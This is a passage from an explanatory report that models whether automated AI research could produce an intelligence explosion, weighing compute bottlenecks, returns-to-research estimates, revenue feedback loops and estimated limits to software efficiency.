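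The two estimates differ because they use prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose price is rising probably cannot do without it.

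Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is about nine dollars of other research compute for every dollar spent on final runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong one would not matter, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted, since a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The second equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weak evidence for it because training compute appears on both sides.

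The contrast between the two estimates persisted when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, where they had the best wage data (2.30 and −0.01), and when they used only data from 2020 onwards (1.49 and −0.77). More importantly, the first estimate fell to 0.89 when they adjusted the price of compute to allow for better algorithms, which make each operation more useful. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this adjustment moves the estimate from above the threshold of 1 to below it. An estimate of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling above 300-fold. Compute would then be a bottleneck in principle, but a much weaker one than capital in manufacturing.

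### Getting more from the same chips

The choice between the two estimates depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can predict how a method will behave at the frontier from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but treat it as fixed. AI that could make these predictions better than people would raise the factor and make compute less of a bottleneck.

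Davidson adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvement also makes the frontier model more capable, so it doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run at the frontier. The benefit depends on whether researchers can still learn from models well behind the frontier. Some improvements show their value only in larger training runs, which limits what researchers can learn from smaller ones.

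AI researchers disagree about how much faster progress would be with far more research labour. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour and enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute would otherwise grow at the usual rate. The researchers thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run.

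The researchers' range is too wide to settle the value of ρ. If the weights are equal, efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, then a 900-fold increase in labour gives a pace multiplier of 2.6 when ρ is −0.4, 4.9 when it is −0.2, and 13 when it is 0. All three lie within the researchers' range. The interviews took place in March 2024, and the participants, whom Forethought found through its own contacts, probably expected faster progress than most researchers do.

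The researchers expected AI to speed up small experiments most, because the coding time for these costs more than the compute. They expected large experiments to benefit less, because staff usually remove bugs at small scale first. Some methods also fail in small tests but work in larger models. One researcher said that training a model on human ratings of its answers might not improve GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

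Choosing better experiments might save more. One researcher thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that abundant AI labour could find more of them. Another thought that people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments. The researchers also disagreed about whether companies could use their chips much more efficiently, since engineers have already put great effort into large runs.

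Some work needs little compute. For example, companies could write better prompts, build better tools around existing models, or fine-tune many specialised versions of them. One researcher said that a shortage of skilled people limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does. Davidson argues that compute is a hard bottleneck only if it limits every route to better AI, because a company can switch to whichever route makes the best use of its labour. However, progress will stay fast only if that route has enough improvements left to find, and better tools may not improve a weak model's results much.

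### Moving or buying chips

A company can also give experiments a larger share of its chips. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company with automated research would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and 5% to 10% for running its AI researchers. Taking compute from final training runs would help little, at least on OpenAI's 2024 figures. Moving their entire 10% share to other research would raise research compute by about 11%. With equal weights, that would speed up algorithmic progress by about 5%, but would leave the company with no new model to release.

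Buying chips adds more but takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Spending has since grown faster. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

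AI could eventually help make chips and pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's technology, while the extra economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The result does not contradict Epoch AI's argument about software alone, because the model also includes feedback through hardware and the wider economy.

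### How long a training run should last

However quickly researchers find improvements, the next model has to finish training before anyone can use it. A longer run performs more operations, but it uses the methods and chips the developer chose at the start. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would do worse than runs that started later with better algorithms and hardware.

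A short calculation shows why. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and that better methods and hardware raise the effective compute it gets from a month of training by g log points a year. Starting T years before the deadline gives an amount of effective compute proportional to:

T × e<sup>−gT</sup>

The first factor is the length of the run, and the second accounts for the efficiency lost by using older methods. Their product is largest when T = 1/g. If efficiency triples each year and the hardware stays the same, g is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and the best length is about 11 months. If hardware also improves, the best length is shorter. In 2025, Epoch AI updated the estimates behind the 2022 analysis and concluded that frontier training runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

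If AI made algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall from 11 months to about three and a half. The same chips would then perform less than a third as many operations in each run. This is a one-off loss, and faster algorithmic progress would make up for it in about four months. Training time therefore delays the benefits of faster research but doesn't cap the pace of progress. Developers can shorten the delay by improving an existing model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch.

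### How many researchers can work at once

Adding researchers also helps less when they duplicate one another's work. Most growth models account for this by raising total research input to a power below 1. If the power is 0.7, doubling both labour and compute makes progress 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and a tenfold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress 2.2-fold instead of 3.2-fold. But these models still allow progress to be arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many top researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to finish before others can begin.

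In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) proposes a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. He compares AI research to improving a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and his examples include Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, either research effort or these tools can hold back progress, whichever is scarcer.

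More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but they do not shorten an experiment in which each calculation depends on the one before. A company also could not avoid these sequential steps by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models. A device that could store them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

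Trammell applies his constraint to forecasts in which automated research accelerates without limit. If the tools for working in parallel improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the forecast stands. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress permanently without making it accelerate indefinitely.

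AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. In Prime Intellect's experiment, even different models found mostly the same useful ideas. Developers can give each agent a different starting direction, as Anthropic did, and might eventually train models to think less alike.

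No one has measured where this limit lies for AI research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to see when extra agents begin to duplicate work. Researchers would have to separate that effect from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. To measure the compute bottleneck, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such a trial would avoid the circular assumptions in the company data, but only a large AI company could afford to run it at the scale of frontier models.

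## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Bottlenecks determine how much faster research goes when a company suddenly gains a large amount of AI labour. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose a doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes twice as much work, the researchers finish it in the same time as the last one. Progress slows if it takes three times as much work and speeds up if it takes only one and a half times as much.

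### The Jones model

Most economic work on this question builds on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it takes this form:

growth rate of A = θ × A<sup>−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

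The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 2, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate to a quarter, so the company needs four times the effort to keep growing at the same rate. Over a long period of steady growth, each doubling of effort therefore brings half a doubling of efficiency, which is what an r of 0.5 means. For any r, effort has to rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup> with each doubling of efficiency to keep growth steady.

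With a fixed team of people, progress slows whenever β is above zero, even if r is very high. It could accelerate only if past discoveries made new ones easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that past discoveries make new ones harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They cite two studies that found the same in software, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

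### Why the threshold is 1

AI changes this result because efficiency feeds back into effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and every gain in efficiency lets the company run proportionally more AI researchers. Effort is then c × A, where c is the company's computing power. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ − β</sup>

If computing power stays constant, only the last term changes. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and falls if r is below 1. If r equals 1, the extra AI labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and efficiency grows exponentially.

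Each doubling takes 2<sup>λ(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Effort needed to keep the pace after one doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 100% longer | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4-fold | 19% longer | 12 years |
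| 1 | 2-fold | the same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.7-fold | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4-fold | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Values of r just above and just below 1 are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take 22 months if r is 0.8 and 16 months if r is 1.25, and ordinary variation between model releases could hide that difference.

For any r above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date because it leaves out the minimum cycle length in Forethought's analysis. So an r above 1 is enough for acceleration but not infinite growth.

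### How far a weaker loop goes

If r is below 1 and computing power is constant, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency eventually grows as a power of time. With λ at 1, it grows in proportion to time when r is 0.5 and to the fourth power of time when r is 0.8. In the latter case, after a long period, doubling the elapsed time multiplies efficiency by 16.

A weak loop can also turn an outside boost into a much larger gain. Suppose a company has fully automated its research and its efficiency and computing power are both growing steadily. It then gets ten times as much computing power for research as it would otherwise have had. If r is 0.5, the extra effort eventually raises efficiency 10<sup>0.5</sup>-fold, or about 3.2-fold. The company can then run 3.2 times as many AI researchers, who raise efficiency a further 10<sup>0.25</sup>-fold, or about 1.8-fold, and so on. The exponents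 (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ...) add up to 1, so efficiency rises 10-fold in total.

In general, multiplying research compute by m eventually multiplies efficiency by:

m<sup>r + r² + r³ + …</sup> = m<sup>r/(1 − r)</sup>

For a tenfold increase in compute and an r of 0.8, the exponent is 4 and the total gain is 10,000-fold. This is still a one-off gain, because progress returns to its old rate once the loop stops adding gains. But if efficiency normally triples each year, a 10-fold gain puts the company about two years ahead of its old path, and a 10,000-fold gain more than eight years ahead.

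The larger gain also takes longer to arrive. With λ at 1 and efficiency tripling each year before the boost, if r were 0.5, the company would be ahead by a factor of 7 after a year, most of the way to its limit. If r were 0.8, it would be ahead by a factor of 100 after a year and about 3,500 after five. Efficiency would grow 300-fold in that first year instead of threefold, which would look like an intelligence explosion to observers even though r is below the threshold.

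### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with progress in many industries, products and firms. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimated an r of about 0.32, which means that each doubling of productivity requires almost nine times the research effort. Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

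The chip figures give a very different r, close to 5, even though Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, output doubled 20 times, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort. Chip progress didn't keep accelerating because people did most of the work of designing better chips. Evidence that each improvement takes more effort than the last shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1.

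These estimates also depend on what counts as a researcher. An essay published by the OECD explains that Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by scientists' wages, so money spent on equipment counts as extra scientists. In AI, most of the money goes to computing power, whose price falls quickly while wages rise. Dividing by wages alone would therefore understate how fast real inputs have grown.

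Software should be a closer guide to AI research than the whole economy is. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, measured r in several kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. The researchers converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes.

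The estimated r for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only weak evidence against an explosion, because the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 and so includes values above the threshold of 1. An important difference between chess software and AI research is that running a test game takes almost no compute compared with testing a large language model.

For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the central estimates of r were all above 1. But each field provided only one data point, because the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years to compare with growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess result more weight, though it still considers an r above 1 for software very plausible.

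### What the data leave out

Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. The central estimate was again above 1, and higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, but the uncertainty was so large that the ranges for all three fields overlapped.

They think better statistics would not fix this. Counting only language papers misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which owe a lot to computer vision. Adding all vision papers would include many that have nothing to do with language. On the output side, researchers have to assume that progress ran at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

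Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't rely on papers. They used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew by 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on compute and efficiency growing 1.1 log points a year, or threefold:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Given such rough inputs, this estimate is effectively at the threshold. It also leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. But many outside ideas may not work at the scale of frontier models, so they may matter less than one would expect from their number.

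The larger problem is that this r describes what happens when staff and experiment compute grow together. In an acceleration driven by software alone, AI labour grows but experiment compute doesn't. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a third of the weight, r has to be three times as high for the loop to sustain itself. Dividing by three lowers the 0.96 estimate to 0.32 and puts all their other central estimates below the threshold of 1 too. With OpenAI's inputs, efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year for the corrected figure to reach 1. Ho's guess of 10-fold a year for all of training gives 0.67.

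Even this correction is optimistic if experiments are a hard bottleneck, as in the CES model with a negative ρ. In that case, the weight on AI labour shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows, so no value of r can sustain the acceleration.

The Jones model treats better AI as more AI researchers, but better training methods also produce smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world, while a modest rise in intelligence might matter more than a large rise in numbers. If so, a threshold based on the number of researchers understates the feedback. But measured intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. Nobody has good data on how intelligence translates into research.

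The threshold of 1 also assumes that A is the efficiency of running AI researchers, while most of the data concern the efficiency of training models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a second loop to their model, in which AI finds cheaper ways to run models and the company uses the savings to run more researchers. Together the two loops could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because agents on the NanoGPT task gained less and less from extra spending.

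Ho and Whitfill's most general objection is that the model was built for an economy where research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research might increase them by orders of magnitude within a few years. Even a precise estimate of r from past data might not hold under those conditions.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of how many human researchers an AI is worth. They ask how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and whether that rise is enough to produce the next gain in capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors is above 1:

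r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. For the last factor, they plotted models' ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute and found a slope of about 6.5. Assuming that better methods raise capability just as more compute does, gaining one ECI point at constant compute requires efficiency to rise by a factor of e<sup>1/6.5</sup>, or about 17%. When r is 1, gaining the next point at the same pace requires a similar increase in research effort. More exactly, the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which they describe as a 15% rise in research effort per ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than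 Opus 4.7 did.

No one has measured the middle factor. For a rough upper estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift in a 2026 survey. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is 4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09 per point, or 9%. The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

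The result changes a lot with the inputs. In the table, a loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Rise per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples yearly | Loop strength if it grows 10-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8-fold | 14% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

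The two smallest rises match the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The largest matches the growth in code added per Anthropic engineer per day between 2024 and mid-2026, though the amount of code is a poor measure of research. To reach the threshold, effort would have to rise almost 12-fold over the 16 points if efficiency triples yearly, but only 3.2-fold if efficiency grows 10-fold yearly.

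The last column probably exaggerates the difference. If estimates of efficiency growth are too low because they attribute gains from better methods to compute, then the slope of 6.5 is too high for the same reason. Correcting both would partly cancel out. The higher rate would strengthen the loop by the full amount only if it came from something that doesn't affect the slope, such as post-training gains.

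The fourfold figure is also an uplift in people's work, and Cunningham and colleagues note that labour is only part of research. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold uplift raises research effort 1.6-fold (4<sup>1/3</sup>), and the loop strength falls from 0.56 to 0.19. They also think the staff's own estimate is very likely too high.

Spending data offer a second way to estimate the middle factor. If a company spends on each input in proportion to its usefulness, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. The estimate also requires knowing how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Work from 2023 on trading training compute against inference compute implies that one ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. At 35%, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on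 running AI researchers to reach the threshold, while at 16% even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Companies don't publish this share. OpenAI has said that coding agents' share of its research compute grew 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was at the start.

The loop could also have been getting stronger over the 16 points, which an average would not show. Suppose research effort did not change over the first eight points and rose fourfold over the last eight. It would then have risen 19% per point in the second half, which gives a loop strength of 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the latest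 models.

### Naam's objection and the other side

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that, on current data, the feedback would have to become about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it needs to be only 1.8 times stronger. Naam's lower figure corresponds to research effort rising 1.6-fold over the 16 points, and his upper figure to a 1.3-fold rise. The staff's own estimate of a fourfold uplift gives the 1.6-fold rise if part of research depends on compute and labour has a one-third weight. The upper figure also requires an uplift smaller than fourfold.

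Naam argues more broadly that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that reaches a similar conclusion. They find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As the history of chips shows, though, r can be well above 1 even when each unit of progress takes more resources. If ideas are getting harder to find, an explosion is less likely, but the loop could still be strong enough to produce one.

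METR's November 2026 assessment attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which makes it harder to claim that nothing has accelerated. This does not refute Naam's main argument, because even a loop with a strength of 0.2 or 0.5 raises the pace each time AI becomes more useful to researchers, and the rise fades only when AI stops becoming more useful. Refuting it would take evidence that the loop itself is now several times stronger than he estimated.

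In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He had previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within three years. He argues that in both fields a computer can check the answers and models can practise thousands of times. He adds that current models work about ten times as fast as people.

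Patel's comparison is relevant to how quickly the middle factor might grow, which the calculations from past data don't settle. The speed of that growth depends on how much of AI research is easy to check. Models have done much worse at open-ended research than at tasks with a score, and checking a proof takes far less computing power than testing a new training method. Patel may also be right about the speed even if the loop doesn't reach the threshold. He expects automation to compress a great deal of progress into a single year, and a large enough jump in research effort could do that even with an r of 0.8.

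Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published his essay, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice. Smith expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects by 2040 either way.

### Paying for more chips

Better models earn AI companies more money, which they spend on chips, so growth in computing power depends partly on AI's abilities. The discussion so far has left this out by treating computing power as constant or as growing for unrelated reasons. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human professional, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making chips, and the extra chips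 would do more work and train better models.

This loop falls outside self-sustaining acceleration as defined here, because computing power grows. But revenue from AI pays for that growth, so the acceleration could last as long as customer demand and chip production allow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out the general condition for acceleration when several loops feed one another. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of three channels must add up to more than 1. The first is the software loop already described. In the second, revenue pays for larger training runs or more data, which make models more capable directly. In the third, revenue pays for more research compute, both for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

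The calibration above gives a rough idea of how much revenue this would take. Let x be the proportional rise in a company's revenue that one ECI point brings, and suppose that its chip purchases rise in step with revenue. The training channel then has a strength of 6.5x, ignoring data. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and r is 1, the research channel has a strength of 6.5 × 2/3 × x, or about 4.3x. With 0.56 for the software loop, the condition is:

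0.56 + 6.5x + 4.3x > 1

Each improvement pays for the next if each ECI point raises revenue by more than about 4%, or about 7.5% with the weaker software loop of 0.19. Both figures are well below the 15% increase in research effort that the software loop requires on its own.

AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year. The 16-point gain since early 2025 works out at about one point a month, so revenue has risen by nearly 10% per point. That would be enough to meet the condition, even with the weaker software loop, if capability gains had caused all the revenue growth, but much of it came from new customers for abilities that models already had. Investors also still pay for most of the companies' computing power, based on what they expect AI to earn later, so revenue doesn't determine how much companies can spend. That could make the loop stronger while investors are optimistic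 and break it if they change their minds.

The condition also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price. This is realistic for one company but not for the whole industry, which can expand only as fast as factories, power plants and data centres do. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because these loops are slower than the software loop. They report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

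In the long run, the money has to come from the wider economy, where AI's effect has been small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If those forecasts are roughly right, AI companies can keep tripling their revenue for a while by taking a larger share of existing spending, but the loop weakens as that share approaches its limit. The loop would stay strong only if AI made the economy grow much faster, which would happen if each chip earned many times what it cost to run.

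## How far software could improve before it reaches a limit

Even a self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself stops accelerating once there is little left to improve. The Jones model assumes efficiency can grow forever, but a limit must exist, because no software running on a pocket calculator could match a human expert. How far current software is from that limit helps determine whether an acceleration ends after a few doublings of efficiency or dozens.

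### Ceilings on parts of training

Limits on single components are the easiest to calculate. A kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best double in speed, because no program can use more than 100%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast such kernels with algorithms that have already improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

A growth spurt, in which AI improves only one part of training, has a limit even if that part can improve forever. Suppose a company spends half its training compute on generating practice problems and half on training a model with them. The two costs add up, and efficiency is the inverse of cost, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of generating problems (A<sub>1</sub>) and of training on them (A<sub>2</sub>):

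1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>

If each of the two steps takes 50 units of effort and AI cuts the effort of generating problems by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5.

The spurt ends because generating problems becomes a smaller share of the total cost. Under the formula, a 1% gain in the efficiency of that step raises overall efficiency by 1% multiplied by its share. The share starts at 50% and falls to about 1%, so the feedback from this work to better AI becomes about 50 times weaker. If people keep tripling the efficiency of the training step each year, overall efficiency goes back to tripling each year, and the company stays seven or eight months ahead of its old path.

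The spurt can resume if AI learns to improve the training step too. If that step needed only a tenth as many units, the total would fall from 50.5 units to 5.5, a ninefold reduction. If generating problems still took 50 units, the same improvement would cut the total only from 100 to 55. The earlier work on generating problems, which had stopped yielding gains, becomes valuable again once AI removes the training bottleneck.

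### Measuring the distance from the human brain

Nobody can calculate a limit for AI software as a whole in this way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates one by comparing AI training with human learning. It starts from an AI system that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, the same scenario Forethought's interviewers had described to AI researchers.

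Davidson and Houlden assumed that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Thirty years of learning lasts about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so it takes a person about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They assumed that training the AI system would take 10<sup>28</sup> operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. On these figures, the AI needs 10,000 times as much computing to learn as a person does. Because both figures are so uncertain, they used a range of 100 to 1 million times.

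Human learning is not a limit either, so they guessed how far software could surpass it.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 |
| Training only on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best features of different human minds | 3 to 10 |
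| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Copies that share information directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low guesses gives almost 10<sup>4</sup>, and the high ones about 10<sup>14</sup>. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10<sup>10</sup> because it seemed extreme and some of the gains might overlap. Together with the gap between AI and human learning, this leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. Effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of normal progress.

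Every step in this estimate is weak. A tenfold error in either the brain's computing power or the AI system's training compute changes the answer by a factor of 10. The largest item in the table, more training data, applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule is that a model should see about 20 pieces of text for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between its cells, and takes in about 10<sup>9</sup> data points in 30 years if each second counts as one. If synapses are like parameters, the brain gets only one two-millionth of the data it should. But a second of sight and sound may contain far more information than a piece of text, and Davidson and Houlden concede that the best ratio of data to parameters could be completely different for a brain.

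Multiplying the seven guesses could also overstate the total gain, because the improvements may overlap. In the MIT ablations, four components together gave a much smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. Similar overlap here could lower the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

Even the low end, a millionfold gain, is far larger than the 700-fold saving in the cost of matching GPT-2 since 2019. However, past savings are only indirect evidence about the limit, because they concern the compute needed for a fixed capability, while the estimated limit concerns how much capability a fixed amount of compute can produce. Davidson and Houlden expect much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. For example, nobody could train a human-level system with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce one piece of a word.

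### Simulating the approach to the limit

Davidson and Houlden used this estimate to simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at a company whose computing power stays constant. They count software as doubling when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has produced half of all AI progress, with more computing power producing the rest. A normal year of overall progress is therefore equivalent to eight doublings of software.

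The simulation has four main inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of normal progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel researchers (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 for the initial speedup, lower than several methods suggested, because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements. Answers from the five researchers Forethought interviewed implied about 10-fold when they were asked for the total, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of speedup separately. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress only 2.8-fold (30<sup>0.3</sup>), because they duplicate one another's work. Making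 each one think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5 (30<sup>0.5</sup>).

The median r is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with five adjustments, most of them rough guesses. The last input, p, is the penalty for parallel work. When p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast (2<sup>0.3</sup>). Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the amount of duplication this value implies.

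In each run, software doubles repeatedly, with each doubling taking 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, set so that it reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, the first doubling takes three months divided by 8, or about 11 days, and the limit is 88 doublings away.

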